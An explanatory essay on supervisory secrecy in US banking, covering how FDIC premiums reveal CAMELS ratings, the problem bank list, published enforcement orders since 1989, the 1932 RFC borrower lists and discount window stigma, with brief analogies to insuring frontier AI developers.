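Suppose a bank has a $2 billion assessment base and earns $25 million a year before tax. If examiners downgrade its management rating from 2 to 3 and change nothing else, its premium rises by about $75,000 a year, or 0.3% of its profit. If its composite rating worsens from 3 to 4 and the formula gives a rate of 12 basis points, the floor raises that rate to 18, adding $1.2 million a year, or nearly 5% of its profit. The premium therefore gives managers a modest reason to fix ordinary weaknesses and a much stronger one to avoid a composite rating of 4.

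For banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the FDIC uses a scorecard that combines scores for the average CAMELS rating (weighted 30%), the bank's ability to withstand losses on its assets (50%) and its ability to withstand a loss of funding (20%). The FDIC multiplies the result by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 that reflects how much it would lose if the bank failed. The total can range from 30 to 90, and the FDIC may adjust it by up to 15 points for risks the scorecard misses. A bank with a total of 30 pays the lowest rate, now 5 basis points, and a bank with 90 pays the highest, 32. The composite rating sets no separate floor or ceiling on these banks' rates.

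The proposed cut would lower small banks' rates by 2 basis points and large banks' by 1, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026). Small banks would return to the rates they paid before 2023, when the FDIC raised rates to rebuild its insurance fund. The Kansas City Fed estimates that the change would reduce established community banks' yearly bill from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion. The comment period closed on 31 August, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The FDIC had not announced a final rule by early December.

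### Why a bank may not advertise a good rate

Each quarter the FDIC sends every bank an invoice and a notice of its "risk assignment", the classification that determines its rate. Under the rule governing these notices, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 327.4*, any part of the assignment that reflects a supervisor's evaluation or other confidential information is subject to the same disclosure limits as examination reports. A bank also may not state its assignment in an advertisement "or in any other public place or manner" unless the FDIC permits it or the law requires it. This ban covers the whole assignment, including anything a reader could calculate from public accounts.

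As with ratings, the ban covers even favorable premiums, because depositors could otherwise infer that a bank that stayed silent was weak. EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized Losses* (2026) reported that 39 of the 4,205 insured banks were on the FDIC's Problem Bank List in the third quarter of 2026. The list consists of banks with a composite rating of 4 or 5, and the FDIC does not name them. If the 3,000 banks with the lowest rates all advertised them, the chance that a silent bank was on the list would rise from 0.9% to 39 in 1,205, or 3.2%. Almost all the silent banks would still not be on the list, but a large depositor would have a reason to avoid them.

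Advertising would also expose downgrades. If a bank advertised a premium of 5 basis points in January and dropped the claim in July, its depositors could infer that its rating had fallen, even if it never mentioned the rating.

### Working back from a premium to a rating

Suppose an outsider learns that an established small bank with a base of $2 billion paid $350,000 for the quarter. That is $1.4 million a year, or an annual rate of 7 basis points. A bank with a composite rating of 3 pays at least 8 basis points, and one with a 4 or 5 pays at least 18, so this bank must have a 1 or a 2. If the bank had paid $600,000, its rate would be 12 basis points, which rules out only a 4 or a 5. If it had paid $1.1 million, its rate would be 22 basis points, and it must have a 3, 4 or 5. The bands alone never distinguish a 1 from a 2, or a 4 from a 5.

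A bank's premium can mislead someone trying to infer its composite rating. The FDIC gives a discount of up to half the initial rate for certain long-term debt, because holders of that debt lose money before the insurance fund does. A bank paying 7 basis points might therefore have started at 12, which is possible with a composite of 3. But few small banks issue much of this debt, and an outsider can look for it in the bank's accounts. The invoice can also blend two rates, because if a rating changes partway through a quarter, the FDIC applies the old rate up to the day of the change and the new one afterwards.

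An outsider who also used the bank's public reports could learn much more than the band. Suppose the bank paid $450,000 for the quarter, which works out at 9 basis points. At that rate, the bands allow a composite of 1, 2 or 3. But she knows the formula and can take all seven ratios from the public reports. If the fixed amount and the ratios together come to 5.6 basis points, the other 3.4 must come from the CAMELS components. Each point of their weighted average adds about 1.5 basis points, so the average is about 2.25 and the most likely composite is 2. She still could not tell a 3 for management from a 3 for capital, because the two carry the same weight. The FDIC posts calculators that estimate a bank's rate under its proposal, according to the *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026). If the proposal takes effect, an outsider could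 enter the public ratios and try different ratings until the estimate matched the premium.

Neither method works well on a large bank. Large banks have no premium bands by composite rating, some of their scorecard inputs are confidential, and the FDIC's own adjustment of up to 15 points could explain almost any unexpected premium. This secrecy is useful because a run on a large bank does the most damage. The June proposal would weaken it for some banks by raising the limit for small banks from $10 billion to $30 billion of assets. FDIC staff expect this to move 76 banks to the small-bank pricing method, which would make their ratings much easier to infer from their premiums.

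Since 2009 the agencies have withheld the deposit insurance expense that each bank reports quarterly, apparently to prevent outsiders from calculating the bank's premium rate. Outsiders can estimate the base on which the premium is charged, because it is essentially the bank's average assets minus its tangible equity, and the agencies publish both. For large banks, the agencies also withhold the amount of loans that examiners have criticised, which feeds into the scorecard.

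But many listed banking companies print their FDIC insurance expense in their annual reports to shareholders. The advertising rule does not obviously apply there, because the expense is a dollar amount rather than a risk assignment. Dividing the expense by the bank's public assessment base gives a rough rate. The expense may include one-off charges, fees to state regulators or premiums for more than one bank, so the estimated rate can easily be wrong by a few basis points, which is enough to put a bank in the wrong band. Premiums are most secret at small banks with no traded shares.

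### Imitation ratings and the problem list

Outsiders who cannot learn a bank's premium can still rate the bank themselves using public information. BauerFinancial, a private research firm, awards banks between zero and five stars, based largely on their public reports. Bank analysts use the Texas ratio, which divides a bank's bad loans and repossessed property by its capital and loss reserves. A ratio above 100% means the problem assets exceed the capital and reserves available to absorb losses on them. After the 2008 crisis, the economics blog Calculated Risk published an "unofficial problem bank list" drawn mainly from regulators' published enforcement orders.

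These substitutes can be reasonably accurate on average and still be unfair to particular banks, because so few banks are in serious trouble. Suppose a screen catches 90% of the banks on the FDIC's list and wrongly flags only 3% of the rest. With 39 problem banks out of 4,205, it would correctly flag 35 and wrongly flag about 125, so nearly four-fifths of the flagged banks would not be on the list. Publishing the official list would clear those 125 banks but expose the 39. Defenders of secrecy therefore have to argue that the harm to the 39 would outweigh the benefit to the 125, or would spread beyond the 39.

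For decades, starting in 1990, the FDIC also published the number and total assets of the banks on its list of problem banks every quarter, which gave a further clue to their identities. In the last quarter of 2021, the total assets rose by roughly $120 billion while the number of banks fell slightly. At least one large bank must have joined the list, and few American banks were the right size. An insurer of frontier AI developers would cover only a handful of firms, so a single published total could be enough to identify one of them.

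The total could also make a weak bank look sound. In March 2008 the banks on the list together had about $26 billion of assets. IndyMac, a California mortgage lender that failed that July, had about $32 billion on its own, so anyone could deduce that it was not on the list.

In February 2025 the FDIC stopped publishing the total assets of banks on its "Problem Bank List". Richter (2025), in *FDIC Ends Disclosing Total Assets of Banks on "Problem Bank List"*, quoted and attacked the reasons given by Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman. Hill feared that the public might identify a large bank on the list, or pick the wrong one, and start a run. The growth of large banks had made identification "comparatively easier", he said, according to Global Relay's *Bank Biz*. He also feared that supervisors might avoid downgrading a large bank in poor condition because they knew the total would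 jump, and that customers might flee a bank that supervisors had downgraded for reasons unrelated to its finances.

Richter replied that the FDIC had published the total for more than 30 years and had only now found it dangerous. That is a fair point, since no well-known run began because of it. He also argued that the run on Silicon Valley Bank was set off by losses in its published accounts and its dependence on uninsured deposits. But he exaggerates what the total revealed by mentioning the bank's collapse right after the total's 2021 jump. Silicon Valley Bank's composite rating was never worse than 3, so it was never on the list.

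Hill's worry about supervisors is the most persuasive of his reasons, because a single decision about one bank would have visibly changed the total. It is also uncomfortable for defenders of secrecy, because if examiners hesitate to downgrade a bank when the public sees only an anonymous total, they must be rather easily deterred from giving bad grades. The FDIC still publishes the number of banks, which changes by one whether the bank is small or large. That number ranged from 39 to 66 between late 2024 and the autumn of 2026.

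### Secrecy abroad

The Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation has charged its members different premiums since 1999. It scored each member out of 100, with 60 points for financial measures and 40 for supervisory and other judgments, and sorted members into four categories. In the early 2020s, members in these categories paid 7.5, 15, 30 and 33.3 basis points of insured deposits. The insurer has published the share of members in each category but kept each member's category confidential.

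A Canadian premium would be easier to decode than an American one in some ways. The lowest rate is half the next lowest, so an outsider whose estimate of a bank's insured deposits was off by a fifth could still tell which of the two rates it paid. But the category reveals less about the supervisor's opinion. A bank needed 80 points for the best category, so one with full marks on the financial measures could reach it with half marks on everything else. An insurer that wanted to publish rates without exposing its supervisors' grades could likewise use a few broad categories and give less weight to judgment. Its premiums would reflect risk less accurately, because banks with quite different risks would pay the same rate.

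The International Association of Deposit Insurers, whose members run schemes around the world, endorsed the American and Canadian approach in its *Core Principles for Effective Deposit Insurance Systems* (2014). It advises insurers that charge different premiums to explain their method to all the banks they cover and make the categories significantly different, but to keep the ratings of individual banks confidential. Insurers have their own interest in confidentiality, which also protects their judgments from criticism. They have mostly followed the advice, so foreign practice offers little evidence about what would happen if an insurer published its rates.

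### Who can check the price

A premium can influence the bank that pays it even if it is kept confidential. The managers see the invoice, know the formula for small banks and can work out what a better ratio or rating would save, such as the $1.2 million the hypothetical bank keeps by avoiding a 4. If that saving is too small to change the bank's behaviour, the FDIC could raise the rates for poorly rated banks without publishing anything.

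Secrecy deprives the FDIC of an outside check on its premiums, though for small banks this loss is limited. Outsiders can test the published formula against the record of failures, and the confidential component ratings account for at most about 6 basis points within a band, although the composite rating can move a bank from one band to another. For large banks, confidential ratings make up 30% of the main score, and the FDIC's discretionary 15 points equal a quarter of the range between the lowest rate and the highest.

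The procedures for correcting mistakes also favour complaints that a bank has been judged too harshly. A bank that thinks its risk assignment is too harsh has 90 days to ask for a review and can then appeal to a committee, though it must take any dispute over its CAMELS rating to its own regulator. Before the FDIC raises a large bank's score for additional risks, it must notify the bank and consider its reply. It can lower the score without telling the bank, provided it has consulted the bank's main regulator. A discount that was too generous could last for years without anyone outside the two agencies knowing.

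Other banks would have the strongest reason to object to this secrecy, because they pay when the fund runs short. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC set out to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors, about $16 billion, from other banks, mostly large ones. Before the failures, those banks had no official way to find out what either one was paying for its insurance.

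## Bank supervisors' judgments made public: the 1976 leak and the 1989 law

In January 1976 the Washington Post reported that two of America's largest banks, Chase Manhattan and First National City Bank (now Citibank), were on a federal list of problem banks. The article on Chase concerned an examination report from July 1974, 18 months earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Chairman Arthur F. Burns statement regarding Washington Post article* (1976).

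A House subcommittee held a hearing on the story on 20 January, which is recorded in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Regulation of Problem Banks* (1976). Robert Bloom, a senior official at the OCC, denied that his office kept a "problem bank list", but he acknowledged a rule that singled out any bank whose criticised loans, weighted by severity, reached 65% of its capital. The office had also kept lists of banks with the two worst overall grades, which covered 133 of the 4,695 national banks in July 1974. His denial therefore rested mostly on the word "problem", which he thought the public took to mean a bank about to fail.

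Bloom complained that some readers had mistaken 65% of a bank's capital for 65% of its loans, and he put the true share of loans at 1% to 3%. His estimate was too reassuring. He also said that a bank his office felt comfortable with would lend about eight times its capital, so 65% of such a bank's capital would equal about 8% of its loans.

Members asked about the rating "2DP/3", which had appeared in the Post. In the code of the time, 2 meant fairly good capital, D was the worst of four grades for loan quality, and P meant poor management. The final 3 was the overall grade, one step above the grade for banks that might be nearly insolvent. Bloom would not say whether either bank had received that rating.

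### What the leak did to the two banks

Both banks complained to the OCC. Leading bankers, the Comptroller, and Federal Reserve chairman Arthur Burns declared the banking system sound. Westbrook Murphy, the OCC's chief lawyer, told the subcommittee that the banks' shares and large certificates of deposit had shown "practically no reaction". He said most of the information was already in the banks' public filings, and that many analysts had reached the examiner's conclusion on their own.

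Bloom gave a less reassuring account. He said the Comptroller had delayed a trip to Europe and spent the Sunday when the first stories appeared getting newspapers to run articles that would balance them. Bloom thought the damage might otherwise have been much worse. Neither man gave the subcommittee any prices or deposit figures. The OCC's position was also awkward, because it wanted Congress to believe both that publicity was dangerous and that this publicity had done little harm.

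Like the later leak of Wells Fargo's ratings, this leak is weak evidence about whether such disclosures cause runs, because depositors had little reason to fear losing their money. Bloom agreed that the consequences of a failure at Chase would be "tremendous", and large depositors could reasonably expect the government to prevent one. Small depositors, such as the subcommittee's chairman, Benjamin Rosenthal, who said he had left his $200 in Chase, were insured up to $40,000.

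That morning Rosenthal had released another confidential measure, covering the 50 largest banks. It was each bank's capital, minus loans that examiners expected to go bad, as a percentage of its total assets. Between 1969 and 1973 the ratio fell from 10.9% to 5.8% at First National City and from 9.9% to 6.1% at Chase. Bloom called the measure virtually meaningless on its own, and the figures partly supported him. Franklin National, which failed in 1974, had a ratio of 4.7% in 1973, but Irving Trust and Marine Midland's New York bank had lower ratios and did not fail.

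Bloom refused to hand over the two banks' examination reports, even in a closed session. He said that 1,800 examiners and 4,600 banks had spoken to one another on the understanding that their comments would stay private. He said bankers let examiners look at anything without a lawyer present, which no businessman would allow a tax inspector to do. He expected examiners to write different and less useful reports if the reports became public. The subcommittee voted 6 to 1 to seek a subpoena, and the OCC referred the leak to the Justice Department.

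One leak could not test his prediction, because bankers could treat it as an accident unlikely to happen to them. A permanent rule would give them a reason to change what they said.

### The FDIC's attempt in 1985

Regulators had been able to issue formal enforcement orders since 1966 but used them sparingly. In *From Confidential Supervision to Market Discipline*, Mathewson (1986) argued that regulators relied on persuasion instead because they feared an order would become public and start a run.

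The failures of Penn Square Bank in 1982 and Continental Illinois in 1984 persuaded the FDIC that it needed help from depositors. In 1985 it proposed to announce its enforcement cases as soon as it began them. Only 57 of the 768 comment letters it received supported disclosure, according to *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019). After banks warned of runs, the FDIC limited the plan to final orders, but the narrower plan stalled.

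The narrower plan covered only banks that the FDIC supervised, so two equally troubled banks could have faced very different publicity because they had different regulators. Informal agreements between a bank and its supervisor would also have stayed secret.

Mathewson also worried that regulators might use publicity to punish banks they did not get along with. On a related question, *Supervisory Enforcement Actions Since FIRREA and FDICIA* (Willardson and Brunmeier, 2006) reviewed about 15 years of orders and concluded that supervisors had not misused the wider powers Congress gave them after the crises of the 1980s. This is fairly reassuring, although Willardson and Brunmeier both worked at the Minneapolis Fed, which is itself a supervisor.

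### A disclosure law in the middle of a crisis

Congress overruled the objections in August 1989, although the timing looked very bad. More than 100 insured banks failed every year from 1985 to 1992. The new law, which dealt mainly with the savings and loan crisis, required regulators to publish every final enforcement order and any later change or termination.

The law did not at first cover "written agreements", which were just as binding, so banks could avoid publicity by negotiating one. Congress closed this loophole for agreements signed after 29 November 1990. *The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis* (Jordan, Peek and Rosengren, 1999) reports that in October 1989 Bank of Boston announced that it was negotiating a written agreement, although it did not yet have to. Reporters then questioned Bank of New England, which had to admit that it was already under one.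 Its managers said they had not considered the agreement important enough to disclose. The bank failed in January 1991.

A published order nearly reveals a bank's rating. From 1980 to 1995, the FDIC issued 2,398 formal orders on safety grounds, 89% of them to banks with a composite rating of 4 or 5. More than half of the orders at banks rated 1 or 2 removed or suspended individual officers and directors. A reader who sees an order to raise capital or deal with bad loans can therefore be more than 89% sure that the bank is rated 4 or 5, but cannot tell which. Under today's pricing, the reader could also infer that an established small bank under such an order is probably in the highest premium band.

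A bank without an order may still have a rating of 4, because its regulator has not finished negotiating the order. Only about a third of the problem banks that received an order from the FDIC went on to fail. The text of an order can also reassure depositors a little, because it lists what the bank must do, such as replace its managers or raise its capital to a set share of its assets.

### How investors and depositors reacted

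Jordan and colleagues looked for orders from 1989 to 1994 against banks with at least $300 million in assets. They traced the listed companies that owned these banks and found the date each order first appeared in the news. They dropped companies that had other major news in the same three days, and those whose shares rarely traded or cost less than $2, which left 35 companies.

They used the previous year's prices to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market. Over the three days around the announcement, the shares' total return averaged about 5 percentage points less than this relationship predicted. After roughly a month, the shares were down by more than 8%, whether compared with the market or with other banks. The fall does not seem to have been a brief panic, though a month is a short time to judge.

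The reaction depended on how much investors already knew.

| Loss-making quarters in the year before | Companies | Share return that year, relative to other banks in the region | Three-day abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −24% | −8.4% |
| 1 | 7 | −29% | −7.4% |
| 2 | 14 | −76% | −3.9% |
| 3 | 9 | −73% | −1.4% |

The one remaining company had lost money in all four quarters, and its shares rose slightly. Investors marked shares down sharply when a bank had not already reported its losses, but learned little from the announcement when it had. This pattern is hard to explain by fear of the word "order" alone.

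Total deposits moved less, falling by an average of 1.7% in the quarter of the announcement. Large time deposits, which are mostly uninsured and held for a fixed period, fell by 10.3%, while small time deposits and current accounts grew slightly. Only three companies lost more than a tenth of their deposits. One lost its largest depositor for an unrelated reason, and the other two were cutting the interest they paid, which a bank facing a run would be unlikely to do.

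The announcements hurt other banks only if they resembled the one in the news. Across all the announcements, share prices did not react at banks in other regions and barely reacted at banks in the same region. But after the Bank of Boston and Bank of New England announcements, which came a day apart, shares in other New England banks fell by an average of 2.6%. Shares in the seven with the most commercial property loans fell by 6.1%, and those in the seven with the fewest fell by 0.2%. Property prices were collapsing in the region, so investors were probably judging sensibly which banks had the same trouble. Still, a 6.1% fall was a heavy loss for banks that no regulator had named, though seven banks are too few to measure it precisely.

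The deposit figures do not show what would have happened to the same banks under secret orders. To make that comparison, Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, used termination notices to identify banks that had been under secret orders. A termination notice names the bank and gives the date of the original order, so an order issued secretly in 1987 and lifted in 1991 left a public record.

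In their 2019 draft, Kleymenova and Tomy estimated that publication reduced total deposits by between 3.2% and 7% compared with secret orders. That is a larger effect than the 1.7% at the 35 listed companies, but much smaller than a run like Silicon Valley Bank's, in which depositors withdrew about a quarter of the bank's deposits in one day. The final version of the paper reports that uninsured deposits fell, especially where the press covered the order.

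### Why a published rating might do more damage

Insurance explains much of the calm, since it covered more than 80% of domestic deposits in the mid-1980s, according to Mathewson. Withdrawals of large time deposits are a better guide to how uninsured creditors behave, but even they may understate the danger, because time depositors generally have to wait until their deposits mature, whereas a company can empty an uninsured current account within minutes.

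An order also comes late, because examiners have to find the trouble, the regulator has to draft its demands, and the bank has to agree to them or lose a hearing. By then most of the 35 companies had reported losses for at least two quarters. A confidential downgrade usually comes earlier, so publishing it would give investors more new information. The nearest comparison is the four companies that had reported no losing quarter, whose shares fell by 8.4%. But a downgrade from 2 to 3 is much milder than an order, so it would alarm investors less. Four companies are too few to show which difference matters more.

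Neither study can measure the effect on candour, because a bank that successfully hid a problem would have received no order. The studies can establish only that examiners still found enough to support many orders after banks knew the orders would be public.

### How publication changed the regulators

After 1989, anyone could look up whether a regulator had acted against a weak bank. In theory, this could have made regulators either stricter, to show competence, or more timid, to avoid lawsuits and blame.

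Regulators seem to have become stricter after the 1989 law. Kleymenova and Tomy found that regulators issued more orders, acted sooner and relied more on signs of trouble that outsiders could also see. Their 2019 draft estimated that an order became about five times as likely. It also found that banks with many bad loans (at the 75th percentile) were 1.27 times as likely to receive an order as banks with few (at the 25th) when orders were secret, and 1.81 times as likely once orders were public. In a 2020 version summarised by Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy teaches, these figures were 1.48 and 1.75. The increase was therefore half as large, so the direction of the result looks more reliable than its size.

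One reason for caution is that some secret orders left no public notice. If every order lasted three years, those issued before August 1986 would have ended before the law took effect. The first of the four earlier years in the 2019 draft would then appear to have no orders, and an unchanged rate would appear to rise by a third, well short of a fivefold increase. A more serious problem is that banks that failed under secret orders before August 1989 left no public notice either, so the recovered orders come disproportionately from banks that survived. The authors later added some orders from 1983 and 1984 found in the National Archives, which should reduce this bias.

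More banks were also in trouble around the time of the law, and Congress was widening regulators' powers. In 1991 it told them to intervene when a bank's capital fell below set levels. An order that follows automatically from a low capital ratio will look like greater reliance on public information, even if public scrutiny does not influence the regulator.

According to the 2020 estimates, regulators became 40% more likely to issue orders, and acted 31% faster, in counties with more newspapers per person. New legal powers applied everywhere, so they cannot easily explain a difference between counties. This difference is the strongest evidence that regulators were responding to publicity, although counties with more newspapers per person may have had different kinds of banks.

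Their orders also grew 46% longer, used more stock phrases and required another five and a half years of education to understand. Bloom predicted in 1976 that examiners would write differently for the public. He seems to have been right, although he was talking about examination reports, which remain secret.

Greater reliance on public signals could be a sign of lost candour. Regulators may have preferred evidence they could defend in public, or banks may have stopped telling them things that the accounts did not show, and either would produce the same pattern of orders. Which of these happened matters a good deal for an insurer of AI developers, because much of the evidence about a model's dangers may be inside the company. An insurer that published its rates might be tempted to base them on published test results and give less weight to an engineer's private warning.

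Banks under public orders improved more than banks under secret ones. In the 2019 draft, their capital ratios rose by 12% of a standard deviation (the typical spread among banks) and their asset quality by 20%. Pressure from depositors may explain this, but regulators also had more reason to enforce orders they had publicly put their names to. If regulators caused the improvement, publication could work even where every creditor is insured and nobody withdraws money. A study that looked only at deposits and share prices would miss that benefit.

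Banks that received public orders were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than those under secret orders, and they failed nearly nine months sooner, according to Chicago Booth. Withdrawals may have caused the failure of banks that could have recovered, which would be a real harm of publicity. But regulators who knew that the public was watching may also have closed hopeless banks before they lost more money, which would be a large part of the case for publicity. The FDIC's losses on each failure would help to distinguish these explanations, since closing hopeless banks sooner should have reduced those losses.

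This record is some evidence against Travis Hill's fear that publicity would make supervisors avoid downgrading large banks, since publicity apparently made regulators more willing to act after 1989. But they were working during a crisis, when the public was more likely to blame them for doing too little than too much.

Publishing enforcement orders has not kept enforcement high since then. According to the trade news site Banking Dive, Brookings researchers used the agencies' lists of orders to track enforcement from 2015 to 2025 and found that it declined at all three federal bank regulators. It fell most at the Federal Reserve, even though the number of banks the Fed supervised had shrunk the least. Banks may have become safer, or their supervisors more lenient. Because the orders are public, outsiders can see the decline and ask the Fed to explain it, but they cannot check the explanation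 against the confidential ratings.

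## The stigma of borrowing from a government lender, in 1932 and since 2007

A bank can choose not to borrow from the government, whereas it cannot refuse an enforcement order. If the names of banks that take emergency loans become public, depositors may leave those banks, and other banks may go without help to keep their own names private. There is evidence of both effects from 1932.

### The list of August 1932

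The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a new federal agency, began lending to troubled banks in February 1932. Only 39% of American banks could then borrow from the Federal Reserve, and President Herbert Hoover wanted a lender for the others. The RFC guarded its borrowers' names carefully, even using secret codes in messages to its own loan agencies (Anbil and Vossmeyer, *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*, 2017).

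In July Congress required the RFC to report its loans to the House and Senate. Hoover thought he had assurances that the reports would stay confidential, according to Time magazine, but South Trimble, the Clerk of the House, decided to make them public. On 22 August the New York Times printed a list of banks to which the RFC had authorised loans in the last eleven days of July. More lists followed from October.

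*Managing stigma during a financial crisis* (Anbil, 2018) compares banks that had all borrowed in secret, only some of which were then named in the newspaper. The comparison was possible because the published lists were unexpected and incomplete. The named banks lost more deposits than the others, which should not have happened if depositors had merely been leaving weak banks. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, reports that a 2015 draft of the paper estimated the loss at 5% to 7% of a bank's ratio of deposits to assets.

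The ratio of deposits to assets can understate withdrawals. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and deposits of 70, and the ratio falls by 6%, from 0.70 to 0.658. If the bank replaces the lost deposits with an RFC loan, its assets stay at 100 and depositors have withdrawn about 4. If it sells assets to pay them, they have withdrawn about 12, because assets fall along with deposits. Even the larger figure is well short of a fatal run, although these depositors had no federal insurance. The comparison is also imperfect because some lists included only loans above $100,000, so the named banks were somewhat older and better connected than the others.

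It is less clear how long the effect lasted. An earlier version of the study, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), found that once later lists named other banks, the stigma faded for the banks named first. Those later lists began in October, so the first banks would have waited at least six weeks for relief. The abstract of the journal version no longer mentions the fading, so that finding deserves less confidence than the one about withdrawals.

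Vossmeyer looked instead at banks that had not yet asked for help, using the RFC's card index to count daily applications in five states. Before the first list, an average of 3.45 banks a day applied for the first time. From then until federal deposit insurance began in early 1934, the average was 0.60. Total requests fell only from 4.71 to 4.03 a day, because existing borrowers kept coming back. The RFC did not become more likely to reject applicants, so fear of refusal does not explain the drop in first-time applications.

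New applications would have fallen somewhat anyway, because banks that had already applied could not be counted as new again. By late August, 696 banks had applied in states with about 1,800 banks. That reduced the pool of possible new applicants by about two-fifths, but new applications fell by more than four-fifths. The remaining banks presumably needed help least, so part of the rest of the drop may reflect lower need rather than fear. But the difference in need would have to be very large to explain all of it.

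The two studies' findings on how long stigma lasted conflict less than they seem to. A bank already on a list may benefit when other banks are listed too, even though a bank not yet listed would still lose its secrecy if it were named. Vossmeyer also cites a 2001 study by Mason, which found that publication had positive effects. Mason studied only Federal Reserve member banks, which could also borrow from another lender that did not publish names.

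In the southern district that Anbil and Vossmeyer examined, banks that kept borrowing from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) after the list of its borrowers was published cut safe assets as a share of total assets by 9 percentage points. Banks that switched to the Federal Reserve, or had always used it, maintained theirs. In *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019) later concluded that only weaker banks still used the RFC, while the confidential lender attracted stronger ones. Sound banks therefore left the RFC faster than weak ones, which is the condition for a label's stigma to grow as people avoid it.

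### How the discount window works

The Federal Reserve lends to banks through a standing facility called the discount window. A bank pledges assets such as business loans or bonds as collateral. The Fed values them, subtracts a safety margin and lends up to the remainder, usually overnight.

Until 2003 the Fed lent below the market rate, so it first made banks show that they had tried other lenders and had a genuine need. Anyone who learned of a loan could reasonably conclude that the bank had few other options. Since January 2003 the Fed has lent to sound banks without asking questions. It set the rate on these loans, known as primary credit, above its target for overnight lending between banks, so that banks would try the market first.

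A bank needs a CAMELS rating of 1, 2 or 3 to get primary credit, so anyone who learns of such a loan can infer that the bank is not rated 4 or 5. That should reassure them only slightly, because so few banks have those ratings, and a sound bank may worry more about why people will think it needed the money.

The Fed does not announce who has borrowed, but the news can get out. In August 2007 the Financial Times reported a discount window loan to Deutsche Bank one business day after it was made. Hu and Zhang (2025), in *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies*, describe a worse case in Britain a month later. The BBC revealed that the mortgage lender Northern Rock had sought help from the Bank of England, and after the Bank confirmed the story, depositors began queuing outside Northern Rock's branches.

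Banks also worried about the Fed's weekly accounts, which gave total discount window lending for each of its 12 districts. A sudden jump in a district's total, like one in the FDIC's old total for problem banks, could cast suspicion on the few banks large enough to have caused it.

When credit markets seized up in August 2007, the Fed cut the penalty on discount window loans from 100 to 50 basis points and offered them for up to 30 days. It told banks that it would see borrowing as "a sign of strength", but few borrowed.

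### Putting a price on stigma

In December 2007 the Fed tried a different method, the Term Auction Facility. Every two weeks it offered to lend a fixed sum, usually for 28 days, to the same banks and against the same collateral as at the discount window. Each bank named the interest rate it would pay. The Fed accepted the highest bids until the money ran out, and every winner paid the lowest accepted rate. Winners received the money three days later. No bank could take more than a tenth of the total, so a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners. At the first auction, the Fed offered $20 billion, received more than $61 billion of bids and lent to 93 institutions.

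These bids let economists estimate what banks would pay to avoid the window. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011), in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, reasoned that a bank could borrow at the window on the same day, for the same period and against the same collateral as at the auction. The window also allowed early repayment, which the auction did not. A bank with no fear of stigma should therefore never have bid above the window's rate.

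Suppose the window charges 2.50%. One bank bids 2.50% at the auction and another bids 2.94%. If the auction clears at 2.30%, both win and pay 2.30%. If it clears at 2.70%, the first bank loses and borrows from the window at 2.50%, while the second wins and pays 2.70%. The higher bid changes the outcome only when the bank ends up paying more than the window charges. A bank that bids 2.94% is willing to pay at least 44 basis points more to avoid the window.

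Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues applied this test to 185 banks in the 21 auctions of 28-day loans between December 2007 and late September 2008. About 56% of the bids were above the window's rate, by an average of 44 basis points. At the auction held a week after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the average was 143 basis points.

They also compared the window's rate with rates in two private markets for short-term secured loans. Over the whole period, on days when private loans cost more than the window's, the gap averaged 42 basis points in one market and 46 in the other. In the two days after Lehman's failure, it averaged about 117 in both. The paper's headline figure of 126 is the average of 143, 117 and 117.

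On a $1 billion loan, a premium of 44 basis points is $4.4 million a year, and a premium of 126 is $12.6 million. An actual 28-day loan would have cost about $340,000 extra at the lower premium and $970,000 at the higher. Most winning bidders paid less than they bid, and their interest bill was about 7.5% higher than it would have been at the window.

The average of 44 basis points leaves out every bid at or below the window's rate. If those bids count as zero, the average falls to about 25. But a bank that bid 44 basis points above the window's rate might have bid more if necessary, so the 44-point average is a minimum for the banks it covers.

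The high bids were probably not mistakes. Half of the banks that ever bid above the window's rate did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered. Banks also could not have assumed that the auction would turn out cheaper, because most auctions after mid-March 2008 cleared above the window's rate. Banks kept bidding at auction for about six months while borrowing from the Fed's window cost less.

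The differences between banks also fit a fear of being identified as a borrower. Banks in the New York district, where a borrower was harder to pick out among the many others, were about a fifth less likely to bid above the window's rate. Foreign banks were much more likely to do so. A bank's confidential CAMELS rating made no detectable difference, so the reluctance was not confined to banks that supervisors thought weak.

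### Why the auction carried less stigma

The Fed kept borrowers' names secret at both facilities, so a difference in secrecy cannot explain why banks preferred the auction. Hu and Zhang attribute the preference to which banks used each facility.

In their model, weaker banks are more likely to need cash suddenly. The weakest cannot risk waiting three days for the auction's money, so they go straight to the window. Stronger banks can wait, and they bid in the hope of a low rate, including some that would not have used the window at all. The auction's borrowers are therefore sounder on average, which makes borrowing there less embarrassing and attracts still more sound banks.

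The keenest bidder in the model offers the window's rate plus p × (k<sub>D</sub> − k<sub>A</sub>), where p is the chance that outsiders discover the loan, k<sub>D</sub> is the harm if they trace it to the discount window, and k<sub>A</sub> is the harm if they trace it to the auction. With an invented 10% chance of discovery, and harm equal to 6% of the loan at the window and 1.6% at the auction, the bank would pay 0.1 × 4.4%, or 44 basis points, above the window's rate. A modest premium can therefore reflect a small chance of serious harm. The premium measures only the difference in stigma between the two facilities, so the window's stigma was larger than 44 basis points if the auction carried any stigma.

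The auction has to pay out late enough that the weakest banks don't bid and spoil its reputation, but not so late that nobody bids. In the model, adding a second window at a higher rate would have supplied less credit than the cheaper window alone. The auction also made the window's stigma worse by drawing the better borrowers away.

Hu and Zhang found some support for this in banks' accounts. Window borrowers had less capital than auction borrowers and relied more on short-term funding. This matches the model's prediction but does not prove that the three-day delay caused the sorting.

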